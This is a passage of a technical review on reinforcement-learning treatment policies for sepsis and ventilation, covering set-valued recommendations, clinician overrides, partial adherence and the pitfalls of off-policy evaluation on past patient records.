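Tang and colleagues based their set-valued recommendations for sepsis on a margin ζ, the share of the best attainable value that the designer is willing to give up. With ζ = 0.05, listing every treatment whose ordinary action value is within 5% of the best could lose much more than 5% overall, because those values assume that every later decision will be the best one. A doctor may instead pick the worst treatment on the list each time, and losing 5% at each of the 18 steps in a 72-hour stay would leave only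 about 40% of the original value.

Their near-greedy rule avoids this by assuming the worst about later choices:

$$\pi(s)=\{a:\ Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\}$$

V\* is the value of the best possible policy. Q^π is the value of giving treatment a now and then the worst listed treatment at every later step. The margin is a percentage because a fixed amount would matter more to sicker patients. A loss of 0.04 is 5% of a survival probability of 0.80 but 20% of a probability of 0.20.

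Tang and colleagues prove that the total loss stays within the margin whichever listed treatments the doctor chooses, provided that a patient never returns to an earlier state and no reward is negative. The proof works backwards from the last decision. If the later lists keep at least 95% of the best value, then the best treatment at the current step also keeps at least 95%, so the current list is never empty. The sepsis task meets neither condition, since patients can move back and forth among 750 states and a death scores −100. On small test problems with recurring states, the method also became unstable when the discount factor γ was close to 1, and the sepsis system used 0.99.

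On records of 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III, half the states had more than one listed treatment at the 5% margin. Patients in the test data had an average return of 73.1 under their doctors' care. One off-policy evaluation method estimated a return of 91.6 for the best single recommendation and 84.3 for the lists, while another estimated 92.2 and 89.7. Using the lists therefore lowered the estimated return by 8% with the first method and 3% with the second. The 8% loss exceeds the margin, even though the evaluation spread its choices over each list instead of always taking the worst treatment.

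Most of the lists grouped similar doses, as a doctor might expect. But some grouped very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. The list would give little help to a doctor treating such a patient, and the apparent equivalence could also come from how doctors selected patients for each treatment.

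Offering the doctor a list of near-best treatments does not correct errors in the model. In the three-dose example, the best true survival is 0.82, and a list of doses within 5% of that would contain the low and medium doses. The faulty estimates put the best survival at 0.90 and the cut-off at 0.855, so the list contains only the high dose. Widening the margin to 12% would admit all three doses, but the list would then give the doctor no help in choosing between them.

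Even a correct list improves survival only slightly if clinicians choose from it by habit. Clinicians in the example choose the low dose twice as often as the medium one. If the list restricted them to those two doses and they kept that ratio, survival would be 0.807, compared with 0.800 without the list.

### Lists that grow with uncertainty

In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) estimate a list's value under an explicit assumption about how doctors choose from it, for example at random or in proportion to past practice. They show that assuming random choice understates the true value as long as doctors choose better than chance. In the three-dose example, doctors who follow habit do slightly worse than chance, yielding 0.807 compared with 0.810 for a coin toss between low and medium.

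They also propose two ways to build a list, both for single decisions. The first uses confidence bounds. It finds the treatment with the highest lower bound, then lists every treatment whose upper bound reaches that level. With the 100 patients in the three-dose example, approximate 95% intervals look like this:

| Dose | Patients | Estimated survival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 0.80 | 0.68–0.88 |
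| Medium | 30 | 0.82 | 0.65–0.92 |
| High | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60–0.98 |

The highest lower bound is 0.68, and all three upper bounds exceed it, so the system lists every dose. This is appropriate because 100 patients are too few to tell the doses apart. With 10,000 patients and estimates close to the true values, the system would list only the low and medium doses.

The second method adapts conformal prediction, a technique that uses cases with known answers to decide how many options a list needs. Here nobody knows the right answers, because the records don't show which treatment would have been best for each patient. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts. On the first, they train an algorithm to label each patient with an apparently best treatment. On the second, they estimate the expected outcome μ of each treatment and use it to compute a score:

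$$\text{score}(x,a)=\max_{a'\neq a}\mu(x,a')-\mu(x,a)$$

The score measures how much worse treatment a is than the best alternative for a patient with characteristics x. The method uses the third part of the data to find the cut-off that 90% of the labelled treatments meet, then lists every treatment that meets it for a new patient.

Wrong labels can make the lists too short, so the method replaces a share r of the labels with random treatments. If the faulty estimates in the three-dose example label the high dose best for everyone, the list contains only that dose. Setting r to 0.2 adds the medium dose, and setting it to 0.5 adds the low dose as well. The random labels lengthen the list without using any information about which estimate is wrong, and the share needed depends on unobservable quantities.

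Both methods aim for a list that contains at least one best treatment with a chosen probability. A list of every treatment always meets that standard, so the length of the list also matters. In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for one group of patients. The conformal method listed exactly those two for 70% of the group when it started from a good labelling algorithm, and for 84% with r = 0.1. When it started from a poor labelling algorithm, it listed an average of 3.45 treatments across all patients. The confidence-bound method found the right pair for 81% of the group with a linear model and 31% with a random forest.

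The researchers also used records of 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, with six hormone doses to choose from. The method listed several doses for most patients and dropped the high doses first as r fell. A doctor could then choose the lowest listed dose to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. The outcome measure was the number of follicles, which did not include this risk. In 32,480 trauma records, the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion, and every method had an estimated value close to that of the clinicians' own decisions.

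### Several complete strategies

A list made separately at each step lets a doctor switch approach every few hours. Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL*, instead offer several complete policies that treat low blood pressure in different ways. They used 10,142 intensive care stays and trained four policies together, minimising

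$$L_{\text{distance}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{diversity}}$$

The first term measures how far the policies are from the clinician policy, and the second how much they differ from one another. A behaviour constraint also excludes any treatment that clinicians gave in 3% or fewer of the most similar recorded states. Futoma and colleagues used the reward, which is based mainly on blood pressure, only after training, to estimate each policy's value. They discarded policies supported by too few records.

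| Version | Policies kept, of four | Estimated value | Difference between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 37.9 | – |
| Full method | 3 | 35.4 | 2.05 |
| No diversity term | 4 | 36.7 | 0.00 |
| No limit on rare treatments | 2 | 41.7 | 2.90 |

The version with the highest estimated value is the hardest to trust. Without the limit, the policies gave appreciable probability to excluded treatments about 29,000 times. Without the diversity term, the four policies were practically identical. The full method produced three distinct policies, including one that mostly used lower vasopressor doses and another that relied more on fluid. Their estimated value was slightly below the clinicians', so the method offers more choice without an estimated improvement in outcomes.

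Futoma and colleagues propose the policies as a starting point for experts, who could review patient charts and perhaps run a trial. This is more cautious than showing three strategies at the bedside. A doctor who followed one in the morning and another at night would be using a fourth strategy that nobody had evaluated.

### Treatments to avoid

A system can instead warn against dangerous treatments and let the clinician choose among the rest. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* that identifying treatments to avoid requires less information from the data than finding the best one. Finding the best treatment requires knowing how every alternative would turn out, but a treatment that has usually led to death in similar patients is worth avoiding even if the best one is unknown.

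They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with a probability of at least 80%, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. To apply this rule, they train a network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Its action value Q_D, with the sign reversed, is the lowest probability of death that a patient faces after the treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The rule then becomes

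$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, serves as a check.

This limit is loose unless a treatment is very dangerous. In the three-dose example, the high dose carries a 26% risk of death, so a policy may choose it up to 74% of the time. The learned policy chooses it 70% of the time and would stay within the limit.

The system's warning flags are stricter. Fatemi and colleagues set a red flag at a 25% risk of death and a yellow flag at 15%. With the true values, the high dose would get a red flag and the other two would get yellow flags. With the faulty estimates, the low and medium doses would still get yellow flags, but the high dose would get none. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that overestimated values produce fewer false alarms but more missed warnings.

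The system was trained and tested on 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Among test patients who died, it gave red flags to more than 12% of treatments 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it identified 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Even these low false-positive rates matter because far more patients survived than died. If the 48-hour rates applied to all test patients, the system would flag about eight of the 282 who died and five of the 2,660 who survived.

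Fatemi and colleagues also compared the treatments patients received with those the networks rated safest, and concluded that better treatments had been available. The comparison depends on the networks' own estimates. It is also hard to interpret near the end of life, because the researchers defined death as the last recorded point before a patient died, which can include the withdrawal of life support. A treatment may then look dangerous because doctors gave it to patients who were already dying.

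The study did not test the system at another hospital or ask clinicians to judge its warnings. The paper insists that nobody should use the system alone to deny a patient treatment. The absence of a warning also calls for caution, because a doctor could take it as reassurance when the records contain too few bad outcomes to trigger one.

### Forms of override

When a system recommends a single treatment, the simplest design lets the doctor only accept or reject it. If the doctor rejects it, the patient gets the doctor's usual care. In the three-dose example, rejecting a recommendation of the high dose therefore gives an average survival of 0.800.

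Another design lets the doctor edit the recommended dose. A doctor who lowers a recommended high dose by one level gives the medium dose, which has a survival of 0.820. Editing is quick when the recommendation is roughly right, but the final dose still depends on the recommendation. If the low dose were best, the same one-level reduction would still give the medium dose.

The system can also prompt clinicians for a reason when they override a recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) suggests short structured answers such as "patient preference" or "institutional protocol", but warns that even ten seconds of extra input is too much when a clinician handles dozens of recommendations an hour. The reason rarely changes the current patient's treatment, but it helps whoever later reviews the system.

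Requiring a second confirmation makes an action harder to take, so the effect depends on which action the designer applies it to. Suppose doctors accept the harmful high dose half the time, and survival is 0.770. If they must confirm twice before giving an unusually high dose, and acceptance falls to 20%, survival rises to 0.788. If they must instead confirm twice before rejecting advice, and acceptance rises to 80%, survival falls to 0.752.

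Overrides are common. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review of medication alerts in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. The rate alone doesn't show whether doctors were right to override the alerts.

### When doctors follow only part of the advice

Over several decisions, following only some of a good policy's advice can lead to worse outcomes than following all of it or none of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models the treatment that patients receive as a fixed mixture of the advice and the doctor's usual decisions. The share of advice in the mixture is the adherence level θ, the probability that the doctor follows the advice at any step, which depends on doctors' behaviour and is not set by the designer.

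Consider a drug that needs close monitoring. Survival is 0.70 if doctors never start it, 0.80 if they start it and monitor the patient, and 0.50 if they start it without monitoring. Clinicians don't normally use the drug, so they aren't in the habit of monitoring for it. The system correctly advises them to start it and monitor. If they follow each step of the advice half the time, survival is

$$0.5\times0.70+0.5\times(0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.50)=0.675$$

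That is worse than no advice, even though every recommendation was right. For any adherence level θ, the result is 0.70 − 0.20θ + 0.30θ². The advice helps only when doctors follow each step more than two thirds of the time, and it does the most harm when they follow each step a third of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any partial adherence level, there are problems in which the loss compared with usual practice is arbitrarily large.

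Average adherence isn't enough to predict the outcome. If half the doctors followed all of the advice and the other half followed none of it, survival would be 0.75. The hospital could achieve the same result by combining the drug and the monitoring in a single order, which doctors would accept or reject as a whole.

The researchers' own remedy is to choose the advice with partial adherence in mind. Their adherence-aware method assumes that, at every step, the doctor will follow the advice with probability θ and otherwise act from habit:

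$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[\theta\,Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')\Bigr]$$

Here Q also assumes this mixture at later steps. In the drug example, the method advises against starting the drug when θ is below two thirds, and recommends starting and monitoring when it is above. It never does worse than usual practice, because it can always recommend what clinicians would have done.

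That guarantee assumes the designer knows the adherence level and has a correct model of how treatments affect patients. The three-dose example has only one decision, so the best advice is the same at every adherence level above zero. With the faulty estimates, the method recommends the high dose, and true survival is 0.800 − 0.06θ. Raising adherence therefore does more harm when the model is wrong in this way, although Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that raising adherence is always beneficial.

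In a standard machine-maintenance problem where the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, advice that ignored adherence achieved up to 13% less return than adherence-aware advice, but the loss disappeared once adherence reached 88%. With a more sensible habit, the largest loss was 4%. The loss therefore depends heavily on what people do when they disregard the advice, which a designer has to find out before deployment.

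People also override selectively. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which retail merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, lowering profitability by about 6%. Overriding helped with products with growing sales, for which the tool had little history, and hurt with products in decline. A doctor's override may likewise be most useful when there are few relevant records, but this experiment didn't involve doctors or patients.

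### Learning from overrides

If overrides contain useful knowledge, a system could learn from them. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, propose a way to do this for long-term conditions such as heart failure. They treat an override as a comparison in which the clinician preferred treatment a′ to the recommended treatment r. Edited recommendations are especially informative because they also show which way the clinician wanted to change the recommendation.

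The meaning of an override depends on its cause, so the method sorts overrides into five types.

| Cause | What the system should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something missing from the record | The information it holds about patients |
| The clinician has the same information but disagrees | Its estimate of which treatment is better |
| Lack of time or staff | Nothing |
| A local protocol requires something else | Its information about the organisation |
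| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to give the treatment | The support it offers the clinician |

Singh and colleagues give the example of an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's results and accepts the recommendation. A recently trained nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on the drug by himself, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. If 35 of 50 clinicians also referred the patient, a simple learning system would rate the drug a poor choice and stop recommending it.

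To prevent this, the method gives more weight to clinicians with greater estimated skill κ:

$$P(a'\text{ preferred to }r)=\sigma\bigl((\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa)\,[R(a')-R(r)]\bigr)$$

R is the estimated worth of each treatment for this patient, and it also depends on how the organisation is paid. The function σ converts the difference into a probability. The system estimates clinicians' skill from how well the current R predicts their choices, updates R with the new weights, and repeats both steps.

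This procedure is partly circular, because it makes clinicians who agree with the system look more skilled than those who disagree. Singh and colleagues therefore propose checking the learned preferences against patients' outcomes. They acknowledge that this check needs careful causal analysis, since a patient who does badly after an override might have done badly anyway. They report no test of the method, which they developed from work on a single deployment, and say they will report the validation of its predictions separately.

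In the three-dose example, such a system would learn to stop recommending the high dose, its worst mistake, because clinicians usually replace it with a lower one. But when the system recommends the medium dose, clinicians prefer the low dose by two to one, so it would also learn their mistaken preference. A doctor who correctly keeps choosing the medium dose would then look less skilled and lose influence.

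The mistake can then become permanent. Once the system stops recommending the medium dose, clinicians can no longer accept that recommendation, so the system collects no responses that might change its estimate. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem and suggest occasionally presenting recommendations that the system has dropped, and comparing its advice with guidelines. Checking outcomes might not be enough, because survival on the two doses differs by only two percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably without many thousands of patients in this state.

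## What do tests on past patient records show?

Researchers usually test a treatment policy on past patient records before anyone considers using it on patients. Each record shows how a patient fared under the clinicians' decisions, but the policy would often have decided differently. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy, and most published survival estimates for sepsis policies depend on how well it does this.

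### Weighted importance sampling

A standard method, weighted importance sampling, gives most influence to patients whose recorded treatment the tested policy would probably have chosen too. The weight of patient i is

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where π is the tested policy, a is the treatment the patient received at step t, and T is the number of decisions. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes G:

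$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A few patients can carry most of the weight, so the number of records overstates the evidence behind the estimate. The effective sample size gives a better idea of it:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and falls towards one when a single patient dominates.

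In the three-dose example, the learned policy gives the high dose 70% of the time and clinicians give it 10% of the time, so each patient who received it has a weight of 7. Patients on the medium dose have a weight of 0.67, and those on the low dose 0.17. The 100 patients have an effective sample size of about 20. If researchers test the policy on the same patients it learned from, the estimated survival rate is 0.874, the same mistaken figure the model gave, because nine of the ten patients on the high dose survived. A new set of 100 patients would give the right answer of 0.762 on average, but a typical estimate would miss it by about ten percentage points, and the true difference between the learned policy and the clinicians is only 3.8 points.

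Longer treatment makes this worse because the weights for successive decisions are multiplied together. A patient who received the high dose three times in a row would have a weight of 343. Yu and Huang compared several estimators on sepsis data and found that importance sampling gave the most variable estimates. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study that plans sepsis treatment with a simulated patient, warns that the weighted version is especially unstable for policies that differ from clinicians' practice.

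### Why combined policies are easier to test

Suppose the records cover 6,000 patients with ten decisions each, and the tested policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision. A patient's weight becomes zero if any recorded decision differs from the recommendation. If the policy matches clinicians half the time, and matches at different steps are independent, only about 6 patients (6,000 × 0.5¹⁰) keep a nonzero weight. If it matches 90% of the time, about 2,090 do.

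| Agreement at each decision | Records that match throughout | Decisions changed per patient | Rough margin of error for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 | ±32 percentage points |
| 70% | 170 | 3 | ±6 points |
| 90% | 2,090 | 1 | ±1.7 points |

The margins assume about 80% survival and equal weights for all matching records. In practice the weights differ, which reduces the effective sample size and widens the margins.

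A combined policy that stays close to clinicians' decisions is therefore much easier to evaluate than a learned policy that often departs from them, but it has less room to improve care. If each changed decision raised survival by 0.4 percentage points, the policy with 50% agreement would gain 2 points and the one with 90% agreement 0.4 points. Both gains would be within their margins of error.

The number of matching records depends as much on the number of decisions as on the rate of agreement. A 72-hour stay divided into 18 four-hour steps would leave about 900 matching records at 90% agreement and almost certainly none at 50%. With one-hour steps, 90% agreement would leave about three. Clinicians change treatment less often from hour to hour, so a policy might agree with them more at one-hour steps, but the shorter steps that Sun and Tang found best for learning would still leave fewer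 matching records.

Researchers who report only policies with enough matching records will tend to report those that stay close to clinicians' decisions. This standard of evidence is sensible, but it can make a combined policy look more convincing than one that departs further from them, simply because there are enough records to test it.

### Early criticisms of the AI Clinician

Even a large effective sample size can't correct for what the recorded state leaves out. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, describe how this can mislead an evaluation when doctors treat sick patients more aggressively. Here is a version with invented numbers, for 1,000 healthier and 1,000 sicker patients:

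| | Healthier | Sicker |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom doctors treat | 10% | 90% |
| Survival with treatment | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Suppose treatment helps only the sicker patients, and the recorded state doesn't distinguish them from the others. The untreated patients are mostly the less sick ones, and 89.5% of them survive, compared with 76.5% of all patients. In an evaluation, never treating anyone would therefore appear to beat the clinicians' decisions, but it would actually lower survival to 67.5%.

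According to Ji and colleagues' account of the early debate over sepsis policies, both the AI Clinician's developers and their critics Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy of giving no drugs had a high estimated value relative to current practice. The estimate came from the same kind of evaluation that researchers use to support learned policies. If an evaluation gives a high score to withholding fluid and vasopressors from everyone with sepsis, a learned policy's high score on the same evaluation is weak evidence for that policy.

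In 2018, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues described a learned policy that associated intensive treatment with death because the sickest patients had received it. The policy recommended milder treatment for these patients, which doctors had rarely given them. Their *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) also warned about small effective sample sizes and poorly chosen rewards. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who had helped develop the AI Clinician, co-wrote the guidelines, so developers and critics agreed on many of the problems.

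Combining the policies by computer wouldn't remove this bias. In the example above, doctors leave half of all patients untreated, so a behaviour constraint that excludes rare treatments would still allow the policy to withhold treatment from everyone. Both the constraint and the evaluation rely on a state that doesn't show which patients are sicker. A doctor at the bedside may be able to identify those patients and override the recommendation.

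Graphs of mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes one by Raghu and colleagues. If a system always recommended no vasopressor, the difference would equal the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality would be lowest where care matched the recommendation, even though the system had learned nothing about treatment.

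### Trajectory inspection

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, and examined the model's predictions for individual patients. They selected cases in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual or the predicted outcome was much better than the actual one. They then compared each patient's simulated course with the medical record, including the doctors' notes.

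One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluid and vasopressors, and scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The learned policy recommended restarting both at larger doses. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor.

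The policy's preference came from very few cases. Of the 161 patients who had received the usual treatment in that state, 148 survived. Only six had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. If both treatments had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician excluded only treatments with fewer than five recorded cases, so this one remained available.

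Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states in which clinicians had least often chosen the recommended treatment. These states accounted for 26% of the steps in the training data.

| In these 100 states | Clinicians' most common treatment | Policy's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of recorded cases | 154.5 | 6.4 |
| States with a vasopressor | 1 | 87 |

The policy recommended a large vasopressor dose in 49 of the patient states. These figures suggest that, for at least about a quarter of the data, the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors came from overestimating the benefit of rarely given doses. They don't rule out undertreatment in other states.

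The other patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died 12 days after the recorded treatment window ended, after he, his family and his doctors had chosen comfort care. In all five simulated courses under the learned policy, he was alive at 90 days. The policy would have given him limited fluid and vasopressors, which could hardly have changed the course of his cancer. The AI Clinician's filter for comfort care would not have excluded him, since it removed only patients who died within a day of the end of the data.

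Two of his five simulated courses ended within four hours. Ji and colleagues traced such early endings partly to how the AI Clinician handled long stays. Its data stopped after 20 steps, and a patient still in intensive care at that point went straight to the 90-day outcome, as if the stay had ended. The model doesn't track which step a patient has reached, so it learned that patients could leave at almost any time, even when very ill.

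The model also often predicted discharge for patients still on vasopressors, although doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them first. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% of recorded stays and 52.8% of simulated stays had a vasopressor dose in the last interval.

A single summary score can't expose such faults. The AI Clinician's high estimated value gave no sign that the model predicted implausible recoveries. Ji and colleagues chose their two patients because the predictions looked suspicious, and they say such anecdotes don't prove the model fundamentally wrong. The counts across many patients are stronger evidence. Ji and colleagues suggest that the policy may need a constraint to keep it closer to clinicians' practice.

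### A timing error in most sepsis studies

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) describes a fault in how researchers prepare patient records. According to Emory University, where Tang works, the team found this fault in 80% of the studies they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment.

The fault comes from cutting a patient's stay into equal time windows. Researchers summarise the patient's readings in each window and pair that summary with the treatment given in the same window. But the summary isn't complete until the window ends, after the treatment has begun. So the program learns as if doctors had chosen the treatment in response to readings that the treatment may have helped produce.

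Two invented patients show what can go wrong. For simplicity, the state is just the blood pressure at the end of a window.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at 8:00 | 55 mmHg | 70 mmHg |
| Treatment from 8:00 to noon | vasopressor | none |
| Blood pressure at noon | 70 mmHg | 55 mmHg |
| Misaligned pair | 70, vasopressor | 55, none |
| Correct pair | 55, vasopressor | 70, none |

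The doctors gave a vasopressor when blood pressure was low and withheld it when pressure was acceptable. In the misaligned records, they appear to have done the opposite. A program trained on these records could learn to treat patients whose pressure is adequate and leave those with low pressure untreated.

Tang and his co-authors showed that policies with this fault would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In their simulations, based on real clinical data, a policy trained on misaligned records didn't change mortality, while correcting the alignment lowered it by 8–10%. It is unclear from Emory's account whether that is a relative decrease or one in percentage points. If 20 in 100 patients would otherwise die, a relative decrease would mean about two fewer deaths, and a percentage-point decrease would mean eight to ten fewer. Either would be a substantial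 benefit, but the simulations can't establish that real patients would gain as much.

The correction is simply to shift the treatments back by one step, so that each summary is paired with the treatment that follows it. Tang, who also led the earlier work on set-valued recommendations for sepsis, says that most papers over the last decade, including the team's own, contain the mistake.

Testing on records that contain the same misalignment doesn't expose the error. The tested policy recommends a vasopressor at a pressure of 70, and the test records appear to show doctors giving vasopressors at that pressure, so the policy seems to agree with good clinical practice and its estimated performance is inflated. Testing on another hospital's records won't help if researchers prepare them the same way.

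The fault also undermines methods that rely on an estimated clinician policy. A behaviour constraint based on the misaligned pairs would keep recommendations close to a practice that no doctor in the example followed. The system might satisfy this constraint and agree closely with the prepared records, but still recommend the wrong treatment. A doctor who sees the patient's current blood pressure could reject the advice.

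Fixed windows cause a separate problem when doctors make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that forcing these decisions into a regular schedule can produce policies that work well only on that schedule. Tests on records divided the same way couldn't detect this weakness. The study warns that falsely optimistic results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

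### When evaluation methods disagree

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights along a patient's course. It learns the action values of the tested policy by repeatedly moving each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

and then averages the values of the treatments the policy would choose. The results usually vary less than those of importance sampling, but they depend on the model's estimates for treatments that rarely appear in the data. In the three-dose example, fitted Q-evaluation on the original 100 patients would also estimate the learned policy's survival at 0.874. Both methods would be wrong for the same reason.

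*EHR-MPC* recommends comparing importance sampling with simulated treatment and treats agreement between them as stronger evidence than either result alone. This is reasonable when the two methods fail in different ways, but agreement gives little protection against error when both use the same records and the same misleading description of the patient's state.

*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, evaluated three policies with weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. One policy imitated clinicians, and the other two learned from outcomes, one using conservative Q-learning and the other a batch constraint. All three recommended more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, as a doctor would expect. The estimated values varied considerably and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the evaluation did not show that learning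 from outcomes improved on imitation.

Changing the estimator can also turn an inconclusive result into a clear one. *Learning from the Unseen* used two estimators to compare simple fluid policies on MIMIC-III, one of which allows for treatments missing from the record or recorded wrongly. The scores are based on SOFA, so lower is better.

| Policy | Estimator without the allowance (95% interval) | Estimator with the allowance (95% interval) |
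|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8–68.8) | 62.1 (60.2–64.0) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4–71.9) | 68.6 (67.0–70.2) |

The first estimator shows no clear difference between the two policies, while under the second, always giving fluid scores clearly higher. It also scores higher than a rule that gives fluid only at SOFA scores of 3 or more (65.9). The second estimator's result depends on its assumptions about how treatments go unrecorded, so it isn't necessarily right. But the comparison shows that documentation alone can change which policy appears better.

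The choice of reward can have a similar effect. Yu and Huang's best policy had an estimated mortality about 3.2% lower than clinicians'. Its reward included measures of blood oxygen and clotting, and leaving them out raised estimated mortality by 1.9–5.9%. Their learned policies generally recommended 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more. Both approaches appeared to do better than clinicians on past records. They conflict as general advice about vasopressors, although they may suit different patients.

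*Position* (2024), which calls for a critical reassessment of the field, tested this sensitivity in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Under some combinations of reward and evaluation method, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned policies. Researchers can therefore use a random policy to check the evaluation. If it appears to outperform clinicians, they should fix the evaluation before drawing any conclusions about a learned policy.

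### VentPilot

VentPilot, published in the Journal of Intensive Care on October 1, 2026, recommends ventilator settings. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and other centres trained it using offline reinforcement learning and intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes the results. Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, leads a group that works on similar methods.

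The developers built VentPilot using records from 3,002 of the study's 4,296 adults, then validated it on 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. The comparison used weights to adjust for measured differences between patients.

Nobody had used VentPilot to treat these patients, so the figures are associations. Ventilator-free days are usually the days when a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with zero for patients who die. If survivors average 20 such days, a group with 25 percentage points fewer deaths averages 5.0 more ventilator-free days, even if its survivors leave the ventilator no sooner. Much of the difference could therefore come from patients who were easier to treat, if the weighting did not account for what made them so.

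The association was smaller at the Mayo Clinic than in Seoul, but this doesn't establish that the system works less well at the Mayo Clinic, because the Seoul group was much smaller and the patients and usual care may also have differed. The association was in the same direction at both centres, which makes a chance result less likely. However, doctors at both may have found it easier to follow standard settings in patients who were already improving.

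The developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured VentPilot over clinicians. Nonalgorithmic points out that this is a separate result on the study's reward scale and isn't the source of the 5.0 days. Neither result can show what the intensivists' preferences contributed, because neither compares VentPilot with a version that leaves them out. The developers call for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

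### Moving to another hospital or department

External validation can show whether a policy's estimated advantage persists in other patients. The AI Clinician and WD3QNE were both tested this way. Such tests address differences between patients, but they share the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. For example, if doctors everywhere give more treatment to sicker patients and the records don't capture how sick those patients are, the same bias will appear at every hospital.

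*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, cautions that results may not hold in other settings or after practice changes. It also notes that records are usually assumed to be complete but rarely are. The review therefore advises treating most recommendations as hypotheses and testing systems prospectively, with safety-focused outcomes, before they guide treatment.

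An emergency department would be a demanding test for a policy developed in intensive care. Emergency doctors often see patients earlier, before many laboratory results are available, and must decide whether to start treatment that an intensive care team would later adjust. A policy that uses 48 readings and several hours of history may have to run on estimates for much of that input. Even if the readings are available, the same blood pressure can mean something different before the first litre of fluid than after the fourth.

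For a combined policy to work at a new hospital, its estimates of both clinicians' practice and treatment effects have to hold there. In the three-dose example, a threshold of 0.15 excluded the high dose. If doctors at the new hospital choose that dose 20% of the time, refitting the constraint to their practice with the same threshold would allow it. Keeping the original constraint would exclude it, but might also exclude a good treatment that only the new hospital uses often. Researchers would need to evaluate both versions on local records, with the local clinician policy in the denominator of the weights.

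### Comparisons that would isolate the benefit of combining

To show that combining helped, researchers need to compare the combined policy's estimated value with the learned policy's as well as the clinicians', because the learned policy might have done as well or better alone. Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026), trained a policy with a term that discourages departures from clinicians' practice. Three estimators put its value slightly above the clinician policy's. To attribute the gains to that term, researchers would also need the result for the same policy trained without it.

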